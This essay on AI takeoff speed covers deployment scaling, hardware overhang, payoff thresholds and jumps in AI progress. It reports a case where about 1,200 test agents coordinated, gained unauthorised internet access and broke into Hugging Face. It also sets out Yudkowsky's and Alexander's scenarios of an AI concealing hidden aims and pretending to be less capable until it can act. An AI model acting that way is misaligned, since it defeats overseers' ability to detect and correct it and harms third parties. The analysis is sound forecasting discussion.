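Some people expect a jump as soon as one AGI exists, because anyone with enough computers can copy software in minutes. AI Impacts calls this argument "deployment scaling". Building the first AGI may take decades of research, but running a second or a millionth takes only more hardware, so the amount of intelligence outside human brains might leap within days. The copies could also supply the huge number of capable AI researchers that a runaway loop in AI research would need.

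According to the "train versus test" argument, the spare hardware would be the computers used to develop the system. Developers use computing power to search for a design that works, to train a system of that design, and to run the trained system. If searching takes much more computing power than training, and training much more than running, a developer who succeeds already owns enough computers to run a vast number of copies.

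A hardware overhang exists when there is more computing power available than a new algorithm needs, so the algorithm can run at great scale immediately. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes how other people who own hardware could switch it to running powerful AI as soon as somebody writes the software.

### How many copies could one cluster run?

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter.

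Suppose a developer trains a model with N parameters on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, then uses the same cluster to run it for another 90:

tokens generated = (6 × N × 15 trillion) ÷ (2 × N) = 45 trillion

That is 500 billion tokens a day, or about 5.8 million a second. If each AI worker generates ten tokens a second, the cluster can run about 580,000 of them continuously. The size of the model doesn't affect this number, because N cancels out. A model ten times as large would need ten times as much computing power to run, but the developer would also have needed a cluster ten times as large to train it in 90 days.

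Ten tokens a second is close to the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts at 380 words a minute. A person thinking at that speed for an eight-hour day would get through about 240,000 tokens. But an AI may need more tokens than a person to do the same work. On software tasks that take a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million. The number of human workers the example cluster could match depends heavily on how many tokens an AI needs to do an hour of human work.

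| Tokens needed for one human working day | Basis | Human workers matched |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Speed of human thought | 2.1 million |
| 800,000 | GPT-5 on software tasks, low end | 625,000 |
| 8 million | GPT-5 on software tasks, high end | 62,500 |

The calculation also assumes that chips are as efficient in use as in training. But when chips generate text, they often spend much of their time fetching data from memory, and Epoch AI assumes that they reach only 5% to 30% of their theoretical speed. If they reach 40% in training and 10% in use, the cluster runs about 145,000 workers instead of 580,000.

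The calculation leaves out the computing power needed for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward training behind reasoning models. A developer who doubled the cluster to fit this stage into the same 90 days could afterwards run twice as many copies. But reasoning models write out long chains of thought, and if a task takes ten times as many tokens, the same cluster finishes a tenth as many tasks.

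Leading companies have far more hardware than one training run requires. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers on the tasks AI could already do, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. An older method, which divides a company's computing power by a rough estimate of the brain's, gives only about 100,000. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), a warning signed by Hinton, Bengio and others, estimates that one developer could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million human researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as present models. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers.

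### Each copy replaces a slightly worse one

AI Impacts accepts that copying would be cheap but denies that it would cause a jump. Most products take much less effort to reproduce than to develop, and software is the extreme case. Yet new programs don't constantly cause jumps, because people had usually already copied a slightly worse program widely. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was nearly as good.

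The same reasoning applies to AI. If a company can run a million copies of either its old model or its new one, switching to the new one raises total output by the same proportion as output per copy, whether that is 10% or tenfold. The number of copies cancels out, much as the number of parameters did, so copying doesn't change the size of a jump measured in years of progress.

Copying does affect how fast a jump reaches the world. The United States had to build its atomic bombs one at a time, so its stockpile was still small in 1946. A company, by contrast, could replace a million copies of an AI with a better version overnight. AI Impacts accepted in 2018 that human-level software would have caused a discontinuity if it had appeared then, because it would have been so much better than anything else running on the world's computers.

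A stronger version of the argument compares AI with people instead of with earlier AI. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the cost of running a model at a given level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together these trends could multiply the "AI population" by 25 every year, while human research effort grows by at most 4% a year.

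Suppose that AI does 1% as much research as people do, and that both trends continue:

| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 104 | 25 | 129 |
| 2 | 108 | 625 | 733 |
| 3 | 112 | 15,625 | 15,737 |

AI effort never departs from its trend, but total effort grows almost sixfold between the first year and the second. At 4% a year, that growth would have taken 44 years. People could use the underlying trends to predict this jump, as they could with the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. It would come from many small advances, so it isn't a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, but it would still surprise people who followed only the total.

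The example assumes that human and AI research are interchangeable, so it leaves out bottlenecks in work that only people can do. It therefore shows how abruptly total research effort could rise once AI can do nearly everything a researcher does, but it gives no reason to expect AI to reach that point suddenly.

### Why a late breakthrough could be sharper

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg presented the hardware overhang argument in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They asked whether a lack of hardware or a lack of ideas would hold AI back. If hardware is the constraint, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, so they will have little left for extra copies. Further progress can then go only as fast as hardware grows.

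If a lack of ideas is holding AI back, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for them. By the time someone finds the right algorithm, computers may be far more powerful than it needs, and developers can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. A longer search makes the change sharper. Sandberg thought a shortage of ideas was plausible because researchers cannot always divide up the work. In his example, 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 people working for ten.

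The overhang could grow quickly today. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At that rate, a five-year delay in finding the algorithm would leave about 120 times as much computing capacity available to run it.

So far, hardware has mostly been the constraint on AI. Developers have trained their best models with about as much computing power as they could get, so little hardware has been idle when each new model arrived. But Sandberg was wrong to conclude that they would have little left to run copies, because he did not allow for the difference between training a model and running it. A cluster just large enough to train a model in three months can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it.

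*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) estimated that one copy of a model might need only a few dozen chips, but that most computing power available for AI already went to running models. A better model therefore takes over machines that were running earlier ones, as AI Impacts' rebuttal requires.

### Mass copying before AGI

OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 was close to a direct test of deployment scaling. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, and OpenAI switched them to the new model within days. But they had already been using GPT-4o, and the switch changed what they could do only modestly. Some liked GPT-4o so much better that OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers.

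Growth in use was also spread out over time. According to Epoch AI, people sent ChatGPT 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2.6 billion a day a year later. Demand and hardware grew over several generations of models, and no single release took the number of copies from almost none to millions.

By 2026, developers were also running many agents together. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Large groups of AI agents therefore existed before AGI, which supports the rebuttal. But the incident also suggests that copying could cause surprises without a new model, because testing one agent may not reveal what a thousand can do together.

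Copies of an AI may share blind spots, so it is unclear how much a larger group adds. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that running many agents in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do.

There will likely be an enormous number of AI agents before any of them can fully replace a person. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Yet Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. If AGI arrives after that, it will replace a very large AI workforce.

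### What if the first AGI is expensive to run?

Reasoning models can use a lot of computing power on each answer, which weakens the assumption that running an AI is always cheap. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million tokens, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI imagines a first system that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000, and few people would want a million copies of it at that price.

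The price would probably fall fast. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling an estimated 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold reduction and much faster than the average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year for another.

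Suppose the first AGI costs $1,000 to do one person's daily work, and its developer spends $10 billion a year running it. That budget pays for the equivalent of about 27,000 workers every day of the year. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the same budget pays for 356,000 after one year and 4.6 million after two. This growth is extremely fast, but people would have time to notice it as it happened.

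The starting price could also be much lower. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for the engineer. An AGI that cost $10 a day would give the same developer 2.7 million workers immediately. Benchmark prices may overstate how fast real work gets cheaper, because developers can tune small models to do well on familiar tests. An AGI's cost on the first day would therefore largely determine whether its copies arrived all at once or over a few years.

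### When copying could contribute to a real jump

The rebuttal depends on there being a predecessor that is nearly as good and just as widespread. A new approach that needed very little computing power might not have such a predecessor. If Byrnes is right about brain-like AI, for example, a human-level system might run on a single chip. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a leading AI chip at the time, so one company could have run about a million such systems at once. The jump would be the difference in ability between these systems and the language models they replaced, which could be very large. With spare hardware, the change would be worldwide within days. No such approach had appeared by late 2026.

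A company could also keep a model private until it was far ahead of anything available to the public. On release, the public would see the whole improvement at once, even though the company's staff had seen each intermediate version. Some delay is normal. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, GPT-4 had finished training by August 2022, and OpenAI released it seven months later. Chan and colleagues note that companies use new systems internally first, and that current reporting rules do not adequately cover AI's use in a company's own research. Outsiders therefore have no reliable measure of the gap. The public evidence shows private leads of months, whereas it would take a lead of years to make a release look like a large jump above the old trend.

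Companies could also reassign the copies they already run. If a developer used 5% of its running capacity for its own research, then cut off its customers and switched all of it to research, it would have twenty times as many copies doing research within a day, without a new model. The company would lose its revenue and might soon run short of computers for experiments. No company has publicly reported doing this.

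Lifting a limit on computing power could also trigger a jump. Suppose governments stop developers from training larger models for two years, while hardware keeps growing 2.6-fold a year. When the limit ends, developers have 6.8 times as much computing power. The largest training runs had been growing about 4.5-fold a year, so a run 6.8 times as large equals only about 15 months of the earlier growth and would leave developers roughly nine months behind the old trend. By AI Impacts' method, this isn't a discontinuity, although more than a year's growth would arrive at once after two years without any.

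No major government had imposed a general cap of this kind by late 2026, so none has been lifted. The closest example is American controls on chip exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Chinese developers might advance abruptly if the controls ended, but mostly towards a level American companies had already reached.

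Copying could create a jump by itself if AI learned effectively on the job. Epoch AI points out that millions of digital workers could learn in parallel and share their knowledge. A million copies would gather about 2,700 years of experience in a day. An earlier model that couldn't learn this way wouldn't improve by having as many copies, so copying would widen the gap between the two models. Developers already do a slower version of this when they train new models on records of how people used the old ones. A sudden jump would require learning on the job to go from nearly useless to highly effective in one generation, and no released model has shown such a change.

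## Is there a threshold beyond which AI suddenly becomes far more valuable or powerful?

Steady improvement in a technology can have abrupt effects. In an example from AI Impacts, boats get a little better every year until sailors can reach an island that was previously out of range.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a similar effect for AI in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In his example, an AI's intelligence starts at 0.1 points and triples every year, but people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal publishes a paper about better benchmark scores. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, and the second begins about two years and four months after the first.

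How quickly AI passes through the human range depends on the width of that range and on how fast AI improves:

years to cross = log(best human ÷ weakest human) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If AI's ability triples every year and the best person is twice as able as the weakest, AI crosses the human range in under eight months. If the best person is a hundred times as able, it takes a little over four years.

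### The gun example

AI Impacts replied that value should normally rise more smoothly than technical performance, because people put more effort into reaching a threshold when more money depends on it. Suppose guns fire bullets at 100 metres a second, and a gun that fired at just over 500 would be a hundred times as useful as one that fired at just under. Manufacturers could charge a hundred times as much for the faster gun, so they would start selling it as soon as they could make it for slightly less than that. The speed of guns would jump, but buyers would pay almost as much as the improvement was worth to them, and makers would spend most of that on production.

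This removes the jump in net value, but net value can still rise very fast once costs start to fall. Suppose the faster gun is worth $10,000 and at first costs $10,000 to make. If the cost falls by 10% a year, the net gain after one year is $1,000. If it falls 13-fold a year, as the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score has done, the net gain after one year is about $9,200.

AI Impacts called the argument theoretical and did not know how well the evidence supported it. AI companies are spending far ahead of their income. In late 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about eleven times its annual revenue at the October rate. Its quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, but its losses were growing too, according to Deutscher's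 *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026).

### Payoffs that nobody is buying

The gun argument applies only to abilities that somebody is trying to buy. No ordinary customer wants an AI that can overthrow a government, so developers have no commercial reason to spend extra to reach that ability early. If it comes as a by-product of more general progress, there is no extra spending to offset the gain in power.

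Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that, for a similar reason, a small gain in ability could abruptly and completely change an AI's behaviour. An AI with hidden aims that could conceal only 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, since its operators would probably catch it. Once it was confident of concealing everything, it could act on those aims.

Gradualists might expect weaker AIs to try this first and fail, which would give people a warning. Yudkowsky thought weaker AIs would instead learn to avoid whatever their operators objected to, and the operators would mistake this for good behaviour. Alexander adds that an AI might pretend to be less capable than it is. If its intelligence were 200 and doubled every six months, and it needed 800 to build a decisive weapon, its best strategy would be to lie low for a year. These scenarios assume that the AI already has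 hostile aims, which smooth progress in ability neither requires nor rules out.

Investors can also misjudge where a threshold is. If guns became a hundred times as valuable at 500 metres a second, but gun makers thought this happened only above 1,000, they would have no reason to pay extra to reach 500. Someone who passed 500 through routine improvements would then get the far more valuable gun at little extra cost.

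Heavy spending on AI shows that investors expect a large payoff, but they could be overestimating how soon it will come. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in October 2026 that AI investment might fall sharply if profits or productivity disappointed, according to the China Securities Journal's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026).

### From slightly worse than people to slightly better

According to the human-competition argument, AI in particular might have a payoff threshold because people do nearly all of the world's intellectual work. An AI slightly worse than people at that work might be worth little, while a slightly better one could take over an enormous market.

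AI Impacts answered that people vary widely in skill, so there is no single human level to overtake. How a machine compares with a person also varies by task, and customers rarely have to choose one or the other for everything. A cheap but clumsy translation program can handle product manuals long before anyone trusts it with a treaty. If thousands of tasks each have their own threshold, AI's total value can rise smoothly even though it takes over each task abruptly.

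The history of AI in games suggests that the human range can be very wide. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses a range from about 800, a beginner's rating, to 2,882, the highest human rating on record. By the usual formula, a gap that size gives the stronger player odds of about 160,000 to one. A program reached roughly 800 in 1957, although the sources for this are weak, and Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 in 2006. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't establish a higher rating.

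AI Impacts made similar estimates for other skills, including one in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

| Skill | Range crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
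| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

The figures for draughts and StarCraft come from short summaries by AI Impacts. AI Impacts (2020) also summarised the photograph test, which covers a much narrower range of human skill than the others, so its figure of three years is not directly comparable with the decades for games.

Even if AI passes human level gradually, an individual customer may experience an abrupt change. In an online discussion, one participant imagined a business that could tolerate errors on no more than 10% of photographs. In 2012 the best program made errors on about 15%, so the business would still have needed people. By 2015 the best program's error rate was under 4%, compared with about 5% for a trained person, so the business would have gone from needing people to preferring machines within three years. But a business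 that could tolerate 20% errors would have switched earlier, so total use could have grown gradually.

AI crossed the human range in mathematics much faster than in chess. In 2021 OpenAI reported that its best system solved 55% of a sample of school word problems, while a small group of children aged 9 to 12 solved 60%. Five years later, AI was settling questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

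Research mathematics is also an unusually good example of a human-competition threshold. The famous problems that remain open are mostly ones that people have tried and failed to solve. An AI slightly weaker than the best mathematicians would solve hardly any of them, but a slightly stronger one might solve many within months. Something like this happened in 2026, after years of progress on easier problems. AI Impacts' answer about the variety of tasks is weaker here, because mathematicians had already solved most of the easier problems over the previous century.

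AI Impacts would reconsider if the range of human ability were very narrow, but the evidence from games and mathematics doesn't suggest that it is. Still, if AI improves fast enough, it can cross even a wide range in a few years, which may leave little time to adjust.

### Starting high

The "starting high" argument is that the first example of a new technology can score high on a measure where nothing had scored before. The first roller coaster raised the most joy anyone had got from riding one from zero to a substantial amount. The first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide, and nobody had to start with tiny aeroplanes and build up to that width. AGI might likewise score high from the start on some measure that nobody yet tracks.

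AI Impacts considered several reasons why AGI might be especially likely to do this:

- It would be so new that it could open up unfamiliar measures.
- If mature AGI would be enormously powerful, the first working version might be powerful too.
- Poor versions might not work at all, much as half a word processor is useless.

AI Impacts replied with its rule that any important advance should also produce a jump in some broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. It also pointed out that humans are general intelligences far below the best possible, so a limited general intelligence can clearly work. Humans also show that a mind can reach human level without quickly becoming vastly more intelligent.

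The number of famous open problems solved by AI is probably the closest recent case, because it stayed near zero for decades and then rose quickly. But this advance also raised a broader measure, the rate at which anyone solves such problems, as AI Impacts' rule predicts for an important advance. So far, AI has not produced a counterexample to the rule. The rule implies only that someone tracking the right broad measure would see a sudden advance, not that such an advance is less likely.

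### Superhuman at some things, unable to do others

A machine can replace a person completely only when it is good enough at every part of the job. By then, it may be far better than a person at most parts. AI Impacts' example is a self-driving car that notices bicycles much better than people do but is not yet safe enough in other situations. Once regulators allow it on the road, bicycle safety might jump.

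The driverless taxi company Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured cyclists than human drivers would have had. If the company's figures are right, the cars started out superhuman at avoiding cyclists, as the argument predicts. But those miles were only about 0.002% of the more than 3 trillion that Americans drive each year, so bicycle safety as a whole could not jump until there were far more of the cars.

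AI Impacts' main reply was that machines can help people before they replace them. Drivers used computers for navigation long before computers could drive, so navigation won't suddenly improve when driverless cars arrive. In chess, people and programs had complementary strengths for years. Two amateurs with ordinary computers won a 2005 tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers.

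AI Impacts accepted that some abilities can't be shared in this way. If a computer can react very fast but can't steer safely, it can't give its speed to a human driver. Similarly, an office AI that works a hundred times as fast as its supervisor can't use most of that speed if the supervisor must approve every step. Removing the need for approval could then suddenly make the work much faster, unless the developer can reduce the number of approvals gradually.

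AI abilities were still very uneven in late 2026. The leading models could help prove major theorems but fell short of an employee in Epoch AI's trial. *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, an essay written before the recent mathematical results, argues that AI will beat people at any task with clear enough criteria for success. The uneven results fit that argument, since a computer can check a proof but can't as easily tell whether a report was worth writing.

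Anthropic's analysis of its customers in September 2025 found that 77% of business use through its programming interface followed patterns of automation, in which the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the AI. In its chat app, the share was about half. Handing over a task doesn't necessarily replace a worker, because a job usually contains many tasks.

There are some signs that AI is replacing workers early in their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University reported in August 2025 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment fell most where AI mainly automated tasks rather than assisting with them. Economists dispute how much of the decline AI caused, and the AI available then was much weaker than today's.

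The IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, estimated in October 2026 that AI would eventually affect around 40% of jobs worldwide, as Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. The estimate combines jobs that AI improves, downgrades and eliminates, so it doesn't show how many workers AI would replace. Overall, the evidence supports AI Impacts' claim that companies can use AI without replacing a whole person at once.

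### When adoption lags behind ability

Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep AI's economic effects small until very late. According to Alexander, he had said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person could buy a self-driving car. An AI taking over the world would not need the government approval that can delay a car for years.

Yudkowsky made a similar point about vaccines. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. If an AI had designed it in an hour, people would have got it less than two days sooner. An AI that could also speed up testing, manufacturing and approval would make a much greater difference.

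The delay could also produce a surge later, if companies can adopt a very capable AI almost immediately. Christiano replied that a slightly less capable AI would take an intermediate time to adopt, so its effects would come in between. But even if adoption time falls gradually, several years of progress can come into use together. The table assumes that adoption takes three years for abilities AI gains in 2030, and less time for those it gains in each later year.

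| Year AI gains an ability | In use if adoption gets half a year quicker annually | In use if it gets a full year quicker annually |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Start of 2033 | Start of 2033 |
| 2031 | Middle of 2033 | Start of 2033 |
| 2032 | Start of 2034 | Start of 2033 |
| 2033 | Middle of 2034 | Start of 2033 |

In the middle column, three years of progress reach the economy in a year and a half. In the last column, all three years of progress arrive at once, even though both ability and adoption time changed smoothly. Christiano's reply therefore holds only if adoption time falls by less than a year for each year of progress.

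Driverless taxis show that adoption can still be slow. Waymo opened a service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but six years later, most American cities still had nothing comparable. Regulation slowed its expansion, but the company also had to build fleets, map streets and show that its cars could handle different conditions. Software such as chatbots can spread much faster, so the effect of adoption time will vary widely between industries.

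### Revenue, productivity and world output

Like the AI in Alexander's illustration, a business can grow at a steady rate for years before it is large enough to affect the whole economy. AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion at the end of October 2026, doubling roughly every three and a half months. That was still less than 0.1% of world output, which is around $120 trillion a year. At that pace, it would pass 1% in a little over a year, but growth had already slowed by the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*.

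US productivity, measured as output per hour outside farming, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate, five weeks earlier, was 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), so a single quarter's figure is not very reliable. Over the whole year, productivity rose 2.4%. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous twelve years but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947.

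Some of the bureau's other figures may be early signs of a larger change. Productivity at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% over the year, and workers' share of output outside farming fell to 52.7%, the lowest since records began in 1947. But total hours worked rose slightly, so any replacement of workers was not large enough to reduce total work. The bureau does not estimate how much AI contributed to any of these changes.

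AI has had little visible effect on world growth. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. War in the Middle East accounts for part of the dip. The IMF estimated that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz reduced growth in 2026 by about 0.3 percentage points, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). In the IMF's optimistic AI scenario, as reported by the China Securities Journal, world output in 2029 is only 0.6% higher than in its main forecast, which is about two months of ordinary growth.

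Christiano's output test is still undecided because world output has not come close to doubling in either four years or one year. Yudkowsky expected output to stay near its trend until very late, so the figures fit his view, but they also fit Christiano's if the most important advances are still several years away.

The test would become much harder for Christiano to pass if superintelligence arrived around 2030, as Patel predicts. Suppose world output first doubled in a single year in 2031. For Christiano to pass, output would also have to double between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030. If it grows 3.4% in 2027, as the IMF forecasts, growth would have to average about 25% a year from 2028 through 2030.

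## Has AI progress since 2018 jumped or followed its trends?

A jump in AI would show up in world output only once AI matters to the whole economy, but researchers have scored AI's abilities directly for decades. Those scores can test the condition that AI Impacts attached to the AlphaZero argument, which was that recent AI should include at least one substantial discontinuity (ten or more years of progress at the previous rate) on a measure people had already tried to improve. AI Impacts added that a single case among many smooth trends would be much weaker evidence and wouldn't indicate where to expect the next one.

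### Go and chess

AlphaGo came slightly before 2018, but it is the example people raise most often. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. On the scale DeepMind used to rate its programs, a 230-point lead corresponds to a 79% chance of winning and equals about one amateur rank. Go programs had been gaining roughly one rank a year since 2006, when they began choosing moves by simulating large numbers of random games.

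| Program | Date | Rating | Gain on previous best, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Before AlphaGo | 1,929 | |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,140 | 5.3 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 4.9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 1.4 |

No single version of AlphaGo gained as much as ten years of earlier progress, but together the versions gained 14 years' worth in about two years. The later ratings come largely from games between versions of AlphaGo, which may exaggerate the differences. Hardware also helped. The first version in the table ran on 176 graphics chips, and DeepMind rated the same program about 250 points lower on a single machine.

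AlphaZero's advance in chess was much smaller. In 2017 it played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Its score of 64% implies a lead of about 100 rating points. In a longer match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6, which implies a lead of about 50 points. The best chess programs had been gaining roughly 50 points a year, so AlphaZero was one or two years ahead of the trend.

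AI Impacts had heard the claim that AlphaZero jumped in the ability to play several games with one system. That may be true, but the size of the jump is hard to measure because hardly anybody had tracked this ability. Researchers had held competitions in general game playing since 2005, but in those a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game shortly before the match. AlphaZero instead trained a separate network for each game, using thousands of specialised chips, so its results can't be compared with theirs. In chess, where people had worked hardest, the jump was small. AlphaZero therefore doesn't meet the condition.

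### The shapes of proteins

AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting how a protein folds, is a stronger candidate for a jump. Since 1994, research groups have competed every two years to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Judges score each prediction from 0 to 100 by how much of the protein it places close to the true position. On the hardest category of proteins, the best group's median score stayed around 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87 in 2020.

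In 2018 the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi estimated that the first AlphaFold had made about as much progress in one protein-structure prediction competition as would normally take two. The competitions are held every two years, so his estimate would put AlphaFold only about two years ahead of the trend.

Whether AlphaFold 2 was a jump depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. Between 2006 and 2018 the best score rose by about 19 points, or 1.6 a year. At that rate, AlphaFold 2's gain of 28 points equals 17 or 18 years of progress. It came two years after the previous record, so it was about 15 years ahead of the trend, which is a substantial discontinuity. But if the 2018 result began a faster trend of nine or ten points a year, AlphaFold 2 was only about a year ahead.

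The trend is based on only two competitions, and the proteins change every time, so some rounds are harder than others. The 15-year figure seems fairer, because someone looking at the scores in 2018 had little reason to expect another rise of that size. About a hundred groups had been working on the problem, so AlphaFold 2 probably satisfies both parts of AI Impacts' condition, though without the clear earlier trend that would make it "robust". AlphaFold 2 is also a specialised system, so we can learn little from its success about how general ability improves.

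### GPT-3 on the trend line

Language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, are closer to AGI. Their most basic measure, prediction error, has improved smoothly. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that this error falls by about 11% with each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, and that the relationship held across more than seven such increases.

The 2021 debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano prompted an exchange about how much this smoothness matters. Matthew Barnett, a forecasting researcher, plotted the best scores on a standard test of text prediction and argued that progress had been broadly continuous, even with GPT-3 included. The test measures "perplexity", and a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

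Published scores broadly support Barnett. The best perplexity on this test fell from about 78 in 2014 to about 47 in 2018, a drop of 0.13 a year in its natural logarithm. GPT-2 reached 35.8 in early 2019 and GPT-3 reached 20.5 in May 2020, a further drop of 0.56 in the logarithm. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken a little over four years. It took 15 months, which put GPT-3 about three years ahead of the trend. This lead overstates the improvement in method, because the older models were trained only on the small collection of text that came with the test.

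Gwern Branwen, an essayist who had followed language models closely, replied that GPT-3 mattered because it showed that making a model larger still worked, which shocked people who had dismissed the idea. He said its impact had nothing to do with its perplexity. He also argued that a trend continues only if somebody finds the next invention in time. AlphaGo may lie near a line drawn through older Go programs, but progress with the older method had stalled, and programs that relied on it alone still couldn't challenge a champion in 2021.

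If Gwern is right about the stall, AlphaGo's jump was larger than the table suggests. If programs had slowed to half a rank a year by 2015, the version that beat Fan Hui would have amounted to ten and a half years of progress instead of five. But most of his argument is about whether trends give warning of new abilities. Barnett could draw his line through GPT-3 only after OpenAI had built it, and the line didn't show what a model with a perplexity of 20.5 could do.

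### Do abilities emerge suddenly?

GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly about 80% of the time, while a version with 13 billion parameters, a thirteenth of the size, mostly failed. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On many tasks, models scored no better than chance until training passed a certain scale, then improved steeply.

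In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford University argued that harsh scoring had created most of the jumps. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, earns credit with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
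|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test gives credit only when every digit of a long answer is right, a model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per digit seems to have learned almost nothing, and the next few improvements look like a breakthrough. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sharp jumps in arithmetic became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tests involved just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. With larger test sets, they found that small models occasionally succeeded where earlier researchers had recorded zero.

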